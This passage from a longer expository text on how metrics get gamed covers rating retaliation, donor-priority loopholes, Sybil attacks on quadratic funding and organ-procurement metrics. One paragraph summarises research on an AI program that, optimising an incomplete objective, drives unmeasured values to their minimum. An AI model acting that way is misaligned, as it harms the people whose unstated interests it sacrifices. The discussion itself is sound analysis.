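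Reciprocity also did some good, because sellers who rated first often got a rating in return, which put satisfactory sales on record. Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies that might stop retaliation without losing this benefit. One hides both ratings until both are submitted or the deadline passes. The other keeps the open ratings but adds a detailed rating that only the buyer gives and the seller can't see individually.

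They tested both with 192 students in a laboratory market. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good and the seller then chose its quality. Payment was automatic, so buyers could not cheat, and any negative rating from a seller had to be retaliation. Everyone sometimes played the seller, which gave buyers a reason to care about their own ratings.

| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus detailed buyer rating |
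|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ordinary ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gain in efficiency over open ratings | – | 16% (*p* = 0.320) | 27% (*p* = 0.027) |

Efficiency here means the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved, which was 47% with open ratings. Both remedies made buyers more critical of mediocre quality. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality with open ratings and about an 80% chance with either remedy. The efficiency gain from hidden ratings could be due to chance, but with only eight independent groups per system, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

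Evidence from working markets is mixed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, began hiding ratings in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were less than positive, though Brazilian buyers may also have had more to complain about. Hiding ratings also lets a dishonest seller keep a bad rating out of sight until the deadline by not rating the buyer, and cheat other buyers in the meantime.

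eBay chose the detailed buyer rating in 2007 and showed sellers only averages, starting at ten ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating still gave a positive open one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating and also complained openly. Some of the praise in the open record was evidently payment for being left alone.

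### Priority for organ donors

A 2008 law in Israel gave registered organ donors priority if they needed a transplant. One aim was to discourage people from accepting organs while refusing to donate. Some ultra-Orthodox groups, for example, opposed donation because they did not generally recognise brain death as death, but their members could still receive organs.

To keep people from waiting until they fell ill to sign up, the designers made anyone who registered after 1 April 2012 wait three years for priority. But *Loopholes Undermine Donation* (Kessler and Roth, 2013) describes a box on the donor card that made donation conditional on the approval of a clergyman chosen by the family. Someone could tick the box, expecting the clergyman to refuse, and still get priority. Even without the box, relatives could block the donation, so a registered donor could privately ask them to do so.

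Kessler and Roth studied the effect with 608 students, who played in groups of eight. In each round, two randomly chosen players suffered a failure that ended their earnings but left two units each, representing kidneys, available for others. The other six each needed a unit, which was worth $4. Before learning whether they would fail, players chose whether to register as donors, which cost some $0.50 and others $4. A registered donor had a one-in-four chance of supplying two units, so registering was worth $2 to the others on average.

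Players registered 40.9% of the time without priority and 69.3% of the time with priority for donors, and average earnings rose from $6.50 to $6.87 a round. Low-cost players earned more, but high-cost players, who seldom registered and so rarely got a unit, earned less, dropping from $6.40 to $5.78. High-cost players registered about a fifth of the time, paying $4 to provide $2 of expected benefit, so even a credit for a real contribution can be too generous.

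In a third version, players could also claim priority without donating. Almost everyone who didn't donate claimed it, so 96% of players had priority. Since priority is worth nothing when everybody has it, the reward for donating disappeared. Registration was slightly lower than with no priority rule, by 4.5 percentage points overall and by 7.7 points among informed players, who could see what others in their group had done. In the early rounds, informed players became less likely to donate for each person who had used this loophole instead of simply declining. The difference between informed and uninformed players was not statistically significant, so it is less certain that seeing others' choices reduced registration further.

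The students were playing for money, without the religious beliefs or fear of death that affect real decisions. Kessler and Roth cite early evidence that registrations and donations rose in Israel after the law, at least temporarily, so the loophole didn't cancel the law's benefit at first. The experiment is better evidence of what may happen once most people know about a loophole and use it.

Donor priority can't depend on having already donated, because by then the donor is dead, and most people who register will never be in a position to donate. The rule has to credit a promise, whose value depends on how likely the person, or whoever decides for them, is to keep it. If a card requires a clergyman's approval and he approves one donation in ten, it is worth about a tenth of an unconditional card. Giving both the same priority rewards people for signing, regardless of how likely they are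 to donate. A designer could reserve full priority for people who register without conditions.

A change to the card can't remove the family's veto. The Israeli law also gives priority to close relatives of people whose organs were donated after death. This credit requires an actual donation, and it goes to the people who could have refused it.

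## Matching funds, false identities and collusion

A record of contributions can also direct a sponsor's money. In a *matching pool*, the sponsor tops up each project according to how much support it gets from the public. New York City, for example, has matched small donations to election campaigns at six to one, up to $175. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that sponsors often choose such ratios and limits arbitrarily. Under their alternative, *quadratic funding*, a project with contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ ends up with

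$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2.$$

The sponsor pays the difference between *F* and what people gave. If four people give 25 each, the square roots add up to 20 and the project gets 400, of which 300 is the match. If one person gives 100, the project gets 100 and there is no match.

The formula favours broad support because a good that many people share, such as free software, gets too little money when each donor considers only their own benefit. If four donors have each given 25, one more unit from any of them raises the project's funding by about 4. Each therefore keeps giving until an extra unit of funding is worth only a quarter of a unit to them. The last unit of funding is then worth 1 to the four donors together, which is exactly what it costs. Buterin and colleagues prove that this works for any number of donors, provided that they are all different people, each acts only on their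 own benefit, and none worries about the cost to the sponsor.

Now suppose the person who gave 100 opens 100 accounts and gives 1 from each. The square roots add up to 100, so the project gets 10,000, of which 9,900 is the match. If the project is her own, she also gets her 100 back.

### A fixed pool moves the loss to other projects

Most sponsors can't pay whatever amount the formula produces. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has a fixed pool for each round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and scales the matches to fit it. According to *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), the total match calculated by the formula reached the size of Gitcoin's pool within the first days of a round.

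Suppose the pool is 300. If the single donor uses one account, the project with four donors gets all of it. If she splits her gift across several accounts, the raw matches total 10,200, so each project gets about 3% of its raw match. The honest project gets 9 and hers gets 291. The fixed pool keeps the sponsor's spending at 300 but doesn't stop her from taking most of the honest project's match.

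Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction α of the full match:

$$F=\alpha\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2+(1-\alpha)\sum_i c_i.$$

With α = 0.1, they calculate that someone who poses as 20 people and gives *x* under each name pays 20*x* and gets back 40*x*. They conclude that fraud needs at least 1/α identities, here 10, to be profitable. But their calculation leaves out the second term of their formula. With that term included, the fraudster gets back 58*x*, and even two identities are profitable. A low α reduces the profit from fraud but doesn't raise the number of identities needed to make one.

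### Real people can leave the same record

A hundred real people who give 1 each also produce a match of 9,900. They may all want the project, or an organiser may have given them the money and promised them a share of the match. They would all pass an identity check in either case.

Real accomplices are less reliable than false accounts, though. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put in $1,000, with α = 0.1, and split the resulting $1,000,000 for a net gain of $9,000 each. A member who secretly puts in nothing still gets about $9,800, or about $800 more than she would gain by paying. (The example omits a term from the funding formula, but including it hardly changes this figure.) The group is likely to fall apart if nobody can check who paid. But many matching pools run on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, where the group's organiser can easily check each member's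 payment.

Collusion can also work without payment. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a grants programme in which voters could not split their votes among accounts. Under *quadratic voting*, a voter who spends *v* credits on a project adds √*v* votes to its total. Suppose two voters with 100 credits each favour different projects. If each backs only their own favourite, both projects get 10 votes. If each spends 50 credits on each project, both projects get 2√50, or about 14 votes, so both voters gain by a factor of √2 without using false identities.

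Quadratic funding can spend too much on a project even when donors have made no deal. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that this happens if donors care about one another's benefit as well as their own. The formula compensates for donors who ignore everybody else, so it overcorrects when they don't. In one example, two people benefit from one project and a single person benefits from another, but that person has many friends who donate for his sake. As the number of friends grows, his project receives almost the whole pool, although the same money would do twice as much good at the other one.

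This resembles what happened at Gitcoin. Six of the eight volunteer round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too much. One doubted that donors had time to read all the descriptions, and thought they gave to projects whose names they remembered.

### Checking identities

A *proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Certainty is hard to get, so Gitcoin has used scores. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, on its fourteenth round, explains that donors could raise the weight of their donations from 50% to as much as 150% by linking accounts at Google, GitHub and specialised verification services. Reviewers and software then looked for remaining false accounts and cancelled their effect on the match.

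| Round | Estimated share of false accounts | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts as a percentage of estimated false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 83% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 170% |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | 84% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 162% |

The estimates in the second column come from people who judged samples of accounts and could have been wrong about who was behind them. The 83% is the number of flagged accounts divided by the estimated number of false ones. In a report on round 11, Bernardineli (2021) describes it as the share of false accounts that the process caught, but some of the flagged accounts may have been honest.

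If the estimate is right, the process flagged about 6,200 honest donors in round 14, more than one in six, even if it also caught every false account. Gitcoin attributes this partly to a cut in human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000. It values the matching money it protected at $879,000, but that figure counts the influence of all flagged accounts, including the honest ones. Many owners of false accounts donated because they hoped projects would later give free tokens to donors, not because they wanted the matching money, but their donations still distorted the match.

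Stricter checks before the round would also have excluded honest people, because not everyone has the time or online history to collect verifications.

Checks also make false accounts more expensive, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose an attacker under quadratic voting has a budget *W*, pays *c* to set up each account and puts *x* into each. She can afford *W*/(*x* + *c*) accounts, which give her

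$$\frac{W\sqrt{x}}{x+c}$$

votes. The best choice is *x* = *c*, which gives *W*/(2√*c*). With a budget of 10,000 and accounts that cost 1 each, she gets 5,000 votes, while an honest voter with the same money gets 100. Making accounts four times as expensive still leaves her with 2,500.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) derives this limit and replays past votes at organisations where holders of their blockchain tokens can vote. At one of them, Uniswap, an attacker with many accounts could have matched the honest vote under quadratic voting for $74,900 on average, about a four-thousandth of the cost under ordinary voting by number of tokens. With a single account, the same money would have bought 0.38% of the votes needed. The replay assumes that no extra honest voters would turn out to stop an attack, and the dollar figures depend on what an account costs. Even so, the discount is so large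 that an organisation without good identity checks would be safer with ordinary token voting.

### Caps and negative contributions

A cap limits how much of the pool a project can take. If the limit is a fifth of the pool of 300, the 100 false accounts bring in 60 instead of 291. But the owner may get around the cap by registering two projects. Under quadratic funding, if the same donors split their gifts evenly between two projects, the two matches before the cap add up to the original one, so the owner can collect up to the cap twice. Somebody has to check that the projects are really separate.

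A cap on matching funds hurts honest projects with unusually wide support. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) covers a round for developer tools in which each project could receive at most 5% of a $200,000 pool. Ten projects reached the cap and together took half the pool. Judging by the reported match per donor, one of them had about 600 donors and another had 29, but each got $10,000.

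Buterin and colleagues also consider letting people give against a project, which subtracts the square root of their gift from the sum. If one person gave 100 against the project with 100 false accounts, its funding would fall from 10,000 to 8,100. The same gift against the project with four honest donors would cut its funding from 400 to 100 and eliminate the match. A rule meant to let the public punish fraud could therefore take a larger share of funding from small projects that somebody dislikes than from fraudulent ones.

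### Discounts for donors who give alike

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) represents total funding *F* as a large square, with the individual contributions as smaller squares along its diagonal. The remaining area is the match, and each pair of donors accounts for $2\sqrt{c_ic_j}$ of it. Four donors who give 25 each form six pairs worth 50 each, for a match of 300, while a hundred accounts that give 1 each form 4,950 pairs worth 2 each, for a match of 9,900.

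In a later post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposes to pay less for pairs who often support the same projects. The rule multiplies each pair's part of the match by

$$\frac{M}{M+T_{ij}},\qquad T_{ij}=\sum_p\sqrt{c_{ip}\,c_{jp}},$$

where $c_{ip}$ is what donor *i* gives to project *p*, and *M* is a number that the designer chooses. However much two people give, their pair can't bring in more than 2*M*. With *M* = 10, two conspirators who each put 10,000 into a fake project get a match of just under 20 instead of 20,000.

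The discount does little against many small accounts. With *M* = 10, the 100 false accounts still get 9,000, because each pair has only 1 unit of overlap, while the match for the four honest donors' project falls from 300 to 86. In a fixed pool, the honest project would get an even smaller share than before, so this defence also needs good identity checks.

The discount also penalises people who sincerely care a lot about the same thing. Buterin concedes this when asked about donors who always support climate projects, but argues that close-knit groups already have ways of cooperating and need less of a subsidy. Another reader points out that two conspirators could each persuade innocent people to support a different fake project. The conspirators would never appear in the records as a pair, so the discount wouldn't apply to them. Buterin agrees, and doubts that any funding rule can separate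 useful projects from those that have tricked their donors.

Miller and colleagues' rule, which Gitcoin calls *cluster matching*, compares groups instead of individuals. For each pair of groups, it separately adds up a project's contributions from people who belong only to the first group and from people who belong only to the second. It then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. A project therefore needs support from at least two groups to get any match.

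Gitcoin knew too little about its donors' social ties to group them that way, so it treats each project as a group. Donors belong to the group of every project they support, and the rule weights their gifts by the share of their money that went to that group's project. If each of the four honest donors also gives 25 to a different second project, their match is 150. If the false accounts give only to their owner's project, they belong to one group and get no match. But the owner can have each account give half its money to one of ten other projects, with ten accounts giving to each. She then gives away 50 and gets a match of 225.

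| Rule | Match for four honest donors | Match for 100 false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic funding | 300 | 9,900 |
| Pairwise discount, *M* = 10 | 86 | 9,000 |
| Cluster matching | 150 | 0 |
| Cluster matching, false accounts spread their gifts | 150 | 225 |

These are raw matches, before scaling to the pool. Cluster matching still removes most of the profit, even from an owner who understands it. An earlier method, which grouped donors by the exact set of projects they supported, was easier to beat. Gitcoin dropped that method because an owner could make every account look different by adding a few tiny gifts.

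Cluster matching can also heavily penalize honest donors. If all four give their second 25 to the same project, their match falls from 150 to zero, even if they chose it independently. One round manager complained about this. Under the published formula, people who support only one project also add nothing to its match, though Gitcoin's operators describe the effect as a strong reduction.

Some projects have lost money this way. Gitcoin's *gg21 opencivics collaborative research retrospective* reports that cluster matching penalised projects that had brought their own supporters to the round, so the operators averaged its results with those of quadratic funding. In the simple example with a pool of 300, the false accounts would get 146 back under that average. In the 2025 round for developer tools, a project called Recon ranked fifth by donations but 28th by match. Gitcoin explained that only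 nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had met the identity and minimum-size rules, though nobody showed that the excluded donors were false. Gitcoin also said that four of the nine came from people who gave to no other project.

### How well cluster matching has worked

Gitcoin ran 38 rounds between late 2023 and the 2025 paper by Miller and colleagues. It used cluster matching, alone or averaged with quadratic funding, in 32 of them, which accounted for about $4 million of the $4.5 million paid out. The paper's adoption rate of 89% matches the share of money rather than the share of rounds. All eight round managers thought cluster matching distributed money better than quadratic funding, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One of the paper's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the project. Adoption reflects operators' preferences and doesn't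 measure how much fraud the rule stopped.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups who cared about one another to varying degrees. Cluster matching came closer to the best possible funding level than quadratic funding or plain donations. But the simulation had one project, an unlimited matching pool and no false accounts, and no donor tried to manipulate the groups.

Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* provides a more direct test. In two rounds in October 2025, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects. Their gifts determined how $300,000 of matching money was distributed, or about eight dollars for each dollar donated. After the identity checks, the operators searched the records by hand for false accounts that had got through. According to Gitcoin, removing the ones they found would have made no practical difference to the results under cluster matching.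 This is encouraging, but it covers only the accounts that the operators recognised as suspicious, and they might have missed those of an owner who spread her gifts carefully.

An earlier version of cluster matching had a stronger guarantee that a group's match could grow only with the square root of its contributions. To ensure this, the rule took an extra square root of a donor's gift whenever the donor had ties to the other group. In practice, the groups overlapped so much that the extra square root applied to almost every gift, and all projects received similar amounts. Gitcoin staff, round managers and grantees objected that good projects no longer stood out, so Miller and colleagues dropped the guarantee.

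### Secret contributions

An organiser who buys donations or votes needs to check that people did what she paid for. MACI, a voting system for blockchains, uses encryption to stop her from checking. Voters submit encrypted votes and can later replace them, so someone who shows the organiser a vote for her project may already have cancelled it. People can therefore safely cheat the organiser, as the member who kept her $1,000 did. A coordinator decrypts and counts the votes, then publishes a mathematical proof that the total is correct without revealing any single vote.

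MACI's coordinator can see every vote, so the protection against bribery depends on the coordinator's honesty, although even a dishonest coordinator can't falsify the count. Secrecy doesn't prevent false accounts, because the person who controls them doesn't need proof of how they voted. MACI relies on a separate identity system to keep them out. Secrecy also doesn't stop people who want the same project from voting for it without being paid.

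A 2025 Gitcoin round for privacy projects combined MACI with identity checks and attracted 7,427 votes for 93 projects. The secrecy made voting more complicated for honest voters. The identity step confused some of them, and one, who called the round Gitcoin's worst so far, couldn't tell whether their votes had gone through. The operators thought that large, coordinated communities could still have swung the result, but didn't know whether any had. Because the votes were encrypted, outsiders can't check them for signs of coordination either.

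## Using several metrics

Cluster matching made fraud harder by requiring support from two groups of donors instead of one. A designer can similarly ask people or organisations to do well on two metrics. The second metric may be harder to fake than the first, and it may also lead people to return to useful work they neglected because of the first.

### Work that a single metric crowds out

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled how rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that isn't measured. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

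Suppose a worker has two tasks, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the effort on each, above or below what the worker would do without any incentive. A unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer. The cost to the worker is

$$C=\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+\tfrac12t_1t_2.$$

Because of the last term, effort on one task is more tiring for somebody who is already busy with the other. If the employer pays α₁ and α₂ per unit, the worker adjusts until the pay for each task equals the cost of slightly more effort on it:

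$$t_1+\tfrac12t_2=\alpha_1,\qquad t_2+\tfrac12t_1=\alpha_2.$$

The net benefit in the table is the value of the work minus its cost to the worker.

| Pay for task 1 | Pay for task 2 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the employer can measure only task 1 and pays its full value, the result is no better than paying no incentive at all. The worker does more of task 1 and less of task 2, and what remains of the gain only just covers the extra cost. Half pay is the best the employer can do with one metric. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula, leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, is

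$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of the two tasks, *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of a further unit on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Here that gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the neglected task is important enough, the best incentive on the measured one is zero or even negative.

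In this example, adding a good second metric raises the net benefit from 0.17 to 0.67, but only if the metric has enough weight. A worker who finds the two tasks interchangeable and cares only about total hours will spend all of those hours on whichever task pays more, so a second metric that pays slightly less than the first changes nothing. If the second metric is noisy, pay tied to it depends partly on luck. If workers dislike that risk, the employer should weaken the incentive on the noisy metric, and then on the accurate one as well, or effort will shift back to the task with the accurate metric.

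### What happens to anything left unmeasured

Adding metrics doesn't solve the problem if something valuable remains outside all of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a program told to maximise only some of the things a person cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. They proved that, as the program keeps optimising, whatever the instructions leave out falls to its lowest possible level. This happens however many things the instructions mention, as long as at least one is missing.

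An organisation with a fixed budget faces a similar problem. Suppose it has 12 units to divide among three services, and the benefit from each service is the square root of the number of units it receives.

| Metrics | Division of the budget | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All three services | 4, 4, 4 | 6.0 |
| Two services | 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 |
| One service | 12, 0, 0 | 3.5 |

The second metric raises the benefit from 3.5 to 4.9. But an organisation that divided its budget evenly before anyone measured it would do worse with two metrics than with none.

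The damage depends on how bad it is to run out of the missing service. The loss has a limit if the benefit of each service is the square root of its budget, but with a logarithm the benefit falls without limit as the third service's budget approaches zero, and no improvement in the other two can make up for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the general conditions for such a loss. Most organisations would stop well before that point, because their staff have consciences and some of their spending is fixed, so I read the theorem as a reason to look for the missing service rather than as a forecast. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person giving the instructions can do better by revising them over time. A regulator can do that too, though it may take years.

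### Sums and minimums

A designer with two metrics must also decide how to combine them. Suppose an organisation scores 8 on both A and B, and that faking a point takes 1 unit of effort on A and 5 on B. If the rule requires a total of 20, the organisation can fake four points on A, which takes 4 units. If the rule requires at least 10 on each metric, it has to fake two points on both, which takes 2 + 10 = 12 units. Separate minimums are harder to game here because extra points on A can't make up for a low score on B.

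This advantage disappears if one easy action raises both scores. If an action takes one unit of effort and adds a point to both A and B, two such actions satisfy either rule.

| How the organisation can game | Total of at least 20 | At least 10 on each |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, at 1 per point on A and 5 on B | 4 | 12 |
| With one action that raises both, at 1 per point | 2 | 2 |

A designer should therefore list the actions that take little effort and note how each one affects every metric. Correlation between the metrics is a poor substitute for this list. Marks in two exams may be correlated because able students do well in both, but someone who cheats in one still has to cheat separately in the other.

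Minimums are also harder on honest participants. Suppose an organisation's true level is 11 on both metrics, and each measurement has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. It would miss a required total of 20 about 8% of the time, but would miss a minimum of 10 on each metric about 29% of the time, because one low measurement is enough to fail. With five such metrics, it would fail 58% of the time. A minimum also gives no credit for scoring above it. An organisation with 15 on A and 9 on B fails, and one with 15 on A and 10 on B can drop five points on A and still pass.

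### How research pancreata counted twice

The United States has 55 nonprofit organ procurement organisations, each recovering organs from deceased donors in its own area. They need certification from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to be paid by its programmes. CMS's *Organ Procurement Organization (OPO) Conditions for Coverage Final Rule* (2020) changed the outcome measures that decide which organisations keep that certification.

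*Impact of CMS Final Rule on Organ Procurement Organization Metrics* (Miller, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes the two new rates. Both divide by the number of potential donors, meaning people aged 75 or younger who died in the area's hospitals of a cause consistent with donation. The donation rate is the share of these people who became donors. The transplantation rate is organs transplanted per potential donor, adjusted for age.

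For each rate, an organisation is in tier 1 if it is not significantly below the previous year's 75th percentile, in tier 2 if it is not significantly below the median, and in tier 3 otherwise. Its overall tier is the worse of the two. An organisation in tier 1 keeps its area for another four years, one in tier 2 has to compete for it, and one in tier 3 loses its certification.

This is a minimum rule, and two rates seem better than one here. Suppose the same staff time could secure either one young donor with four usable organs or two older donors with one each. Counting organs favours the young donor, while counting donors favours the older two. An organisation that must do well on both rates can't specialise in the easier kind of case.

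But the rule also counted a pancreas sent for research as a transplanted organ, although no patient received it. Someone who gave only that pancreas counted as a donor. Consider an area with 1,000 potential donors, 100 actual donors and 300 transplants. Ten more people who give only a pancreas for research raise the donation rate from 10% to 11%, and the organs per 100 potential donors from 30 to 31. Pancreata from existing donors raise only the second figure, but many more of them are available. Collecting them often cost little too, because research grants or the hospitals doing the research had traditionally paid for the recovery.

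Researchers had been receiving 500 to 600 pancreata a year, equal to 1.73% of transplants in 2018, and CMS projected a similar share for later years. Miller, Wood and colleagues checked this projection against the national transplant registry, comparing the 791 days before CMS published the rule on 2 December 2020 with the 791 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research pancreata as a share of organs counted as transplants | 1.7% | 5.1% |
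| Highest share at any one organisation | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Donors who gave only a research pancreas, as a share of all donors | 0.22% | 1.83% |
| Highest share at any one organisation | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Research pancreata made up 7.05% of the organs counted over the last twelve months of data, and their share was still rising when the data ended. The share rose at 36 of the 58 organisations, by more than ten percentage points at five of them, and fell at 19, mostly by very little. Some organisations had no pancreas research centre in their area, which may have made it harder for them to take part.

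A before-and-after comparison can't rule out growing demand from researchers, and the period includes the Covid-19 pandemic. But I think the incentive is by far the most likely explanation, because the steep rise began when CMS published the rule, and the shares of hearts, kidneys, livers and lungs held steady or fell.

Whether this was gaming depends on what the rates were for. Nobody had to lie, and a pancreas may help diabetes research. A federal statute also requires CMS, when it certifies these organisations, to count pancreata used for islet-cell transplantation or research (islets are clusters of cells that make insulin). But the second rate became a worse measure of how many patients get transplants.

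It also affected organisations that had not responded. Miller, Wood and colleagues recalculated the 2021 tiers without research pancreata, including the percentiles that set the cut-offs, and six of 57 organisations changed tier. Four dropped, one of them to tier 3, the lowest. Research pancreata had made up more than 9% of the counted organs at three of those four. The other two rose from tier 3 to tier 2. Research pancreata made up 1% or less of their organs, and they had fallen into tier 3 because other organisations' research pancreata had raised the cut-offs. A concurrent study by another group kept the published cut-offs fixed, so it could identify the organisations that gained but not the ones that lost.

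### The repair

CMS addressed the reporting of research pancreata in a 2024 memo, but changing whether they counted required a new rule. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), published as a proposal in January, would remove them from the definition of an organ, and so from the transplantation rate. Citing the statute, it would still count people who give only a pancreas for islet-cell research as donors. It would also require organisations to keep records of what happened to organs they recovered for research.

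CMS finalised the changes on 3 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026), the new donor definition applies from the 2027 assessment period, so the certification decisions now pending presumably still rest on the old counts. Several commenters had asked CMS to define "qualified researcher" and "bona fide research", the terms that determine whether a pancreas counts. CMS declined and told organisations to follow accepted industry standards.

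In the example with A and B, the cheap action now raises only one score, so the cost under the minimum rule is 12 again instead of 2. An organisation whose transplantation rate is too low can no longer improve it with research pancreata, but one that does well on transplants and has too few donors can still use them to improve its donation rate. At the organisation where 9% of donors gave only a research pancreas, those donors had raised the donation rate by about a tenth. Excluding such donors from the donation rate as well would close the gap, but CMS would then have to find another way to satisfy the statute, or Congress would have to change it.

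The new records may help, since an inspector could ask a laboratory whether it received and used the organs. But without a definition of bona fide research, an organisation could send pancreata to a laboratory that has little use for them, and the inspector would have no clear standard for refusing to count the organs.

### What the two rates achieved

Organisations with low rates recovered more organs after CMS published the metrics, so the pancreas problem doesn't mean the rates failed overall. Much of the increase came from older donors. A second metric can encourage neglected work like recovering organs from these donors, because an older donor with one usable kidney adds as much to the donation rate as a young donor with several organs.

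CMS (2026) reports that the number of organisations in the lowest tier fell from 24 to 10. It also reports that over four years donors increased by 31% and transplants by 25%, which implies about 5% fewer transplants per donor, as would be expected if more donors were older.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because all the organisations faced the same rule and there is no comparison group. The tiers also counted research pancreata, which may explain part of the fall from 24 to 10. The increase in actual transplants is stronger evidence, though other changes in transplant medicine could have contributed to it.

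Neither rate penalises an organisation for skipping patients higher on the list when it places kidneys, and neither measures how carefully staff treat potential donors. WOWO's *Federal Regulators Target Organ Donation Groups, Threaten Decertification for Lowest Performers* reports that federal authorities have shut down at least two organisations in the past two years. In one case, the health department said that workers had ignored signs of consciousness in potential donors. An organisation could have behaved this way and still scored well on both rates, though this doesn't show that the rates caused the behaviour.

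Adding a third rate would be a poor way to prevent this, because if the rates were summed, an organisation could make up for endangering a patient with extra transplants. The November rule instead makes unsound medical practice a separate ground for removal. Crowell & Moring explain that a single incident can be enough if an organisation knew, or should have known, that its conduct was likely to cause serious harm. Extra transplants cannot offset a violation, but the rule works only if somebody discovers the incident. CMS also proposed making organisations review their own handling of medically complex donors, but dropped this safeguard partly because people could not agree on what "medically complex" meant.

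### The organisations' objections and the courts

Organ procurement organisations began challenging the 2020 rule in court in 2025. According to Mondaq's *What Organ Procurement Organizations Need To Know About CMS's New Proposed Rule* (2026), they objected that the two rates were highly correlated, that state death certificates were a flawed source, and that the statistical test was biased against larger organisations. They also argued that CMS had left out process measures, such as how an organisation manages donors. King & Spalding's *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations* (2026) notes that Congress told CMS in 2000 to use both process measures and multiple outcome measures.

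The objection about correlation has some merit. The two rates have the same denominator, so an error in it affects both. If death certificates overstate an area's potential donors by 10%, both rates come out about 9% too low, and having two rates doesn't protect against the error. The objection is less persuasive as an argument about gaming, because most extra donors raise both rates by providing organs that save patients, which is what CMS wants. The overlap did harm when a donor who provided no such organs could still raise both rates.

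The complaint about size follows from the words "not significantly below". Suppose the median donation rate is 10%, and two organisations both have a rate of 9%, one with 1,000 potential donors and the other with 5,000. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for the smaller and 0.4 for the larger. The gap could easily be due to chance for the smaller organisation, which stays in tier 2, but not for the larger, which falls into tier 3. The rule therefore treats two organisations with the same record differently and gives small, poor performers the benefit of the doubt, though CMS could reply that it has better evidence against the larger one.

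On 28 September 2026, a federal court in Florida ruled for the government. Mondaq's *Florida Court Upholds CMS Rule On Organ Procurement Organizations* (2026) reports that the court deferred heavily to CMS and found its ranking system, data and metrics legally permissible, even if imperfect. The court dismissed the claims of tier 1 organisations because they could not show harm.

About a month later, a federal court in Washington, D.C. also upheld the rule, as Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Upholds CMS's 2020 Organ Procurement Rule* (2026) recounts. The court accepted CMS's reasons for preferring death certificates to the old system, in which organisations reported their own counts of deaths eligible for donation. That preference makes sense as a defence against gaming, because an organisation can raise its rate by reporting fewer eligible deaths, but it doesn't control death certificates.

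The organisations had also called the system a "Hunger Games competition" in which some had to lose. The court answered that no organisation's recertification depends on the removal of another. This is correct, because the cut-offs come from the previous year and every organisation could in principle exceed them. But one organisation's reported numbers can still hurt another, as happened when research pancreata reported elsewhere pushed two organisations into tier 3.

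Both courts decided whether CMS had acted lawfully and reasonably, which is a lower standard than whether it had chosen good metrics. An appeal against the Florida ruling is still pending, as are several other suits.

CMS expects 14 areas to be in tier 3 and 21 in tier 2 when the current cycle ends, so 35 of the 55 would open to competition. The organisations' trade association estimates, according to WOWO, that nearly 42% of organisations, or about 23, could be placed in the lowest tier. Organisations near the cut-offs will therefore be strongly tempted to find another low-effort way to improve their scores.

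AOPO's *Organ Procurement Organizations Submit Three New Performance Measures for National Endorsement* (2026) announces that the association has submitted three additional measures of its own for review. Organ procurement organisations know best which parts of their work the rates miss, but they also know which measures would be easy to raise. For each new measure, CMS could ask what the easiest way to raise it would be and whether the same action would raise the others.

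### A weighted sum for kidney transplants

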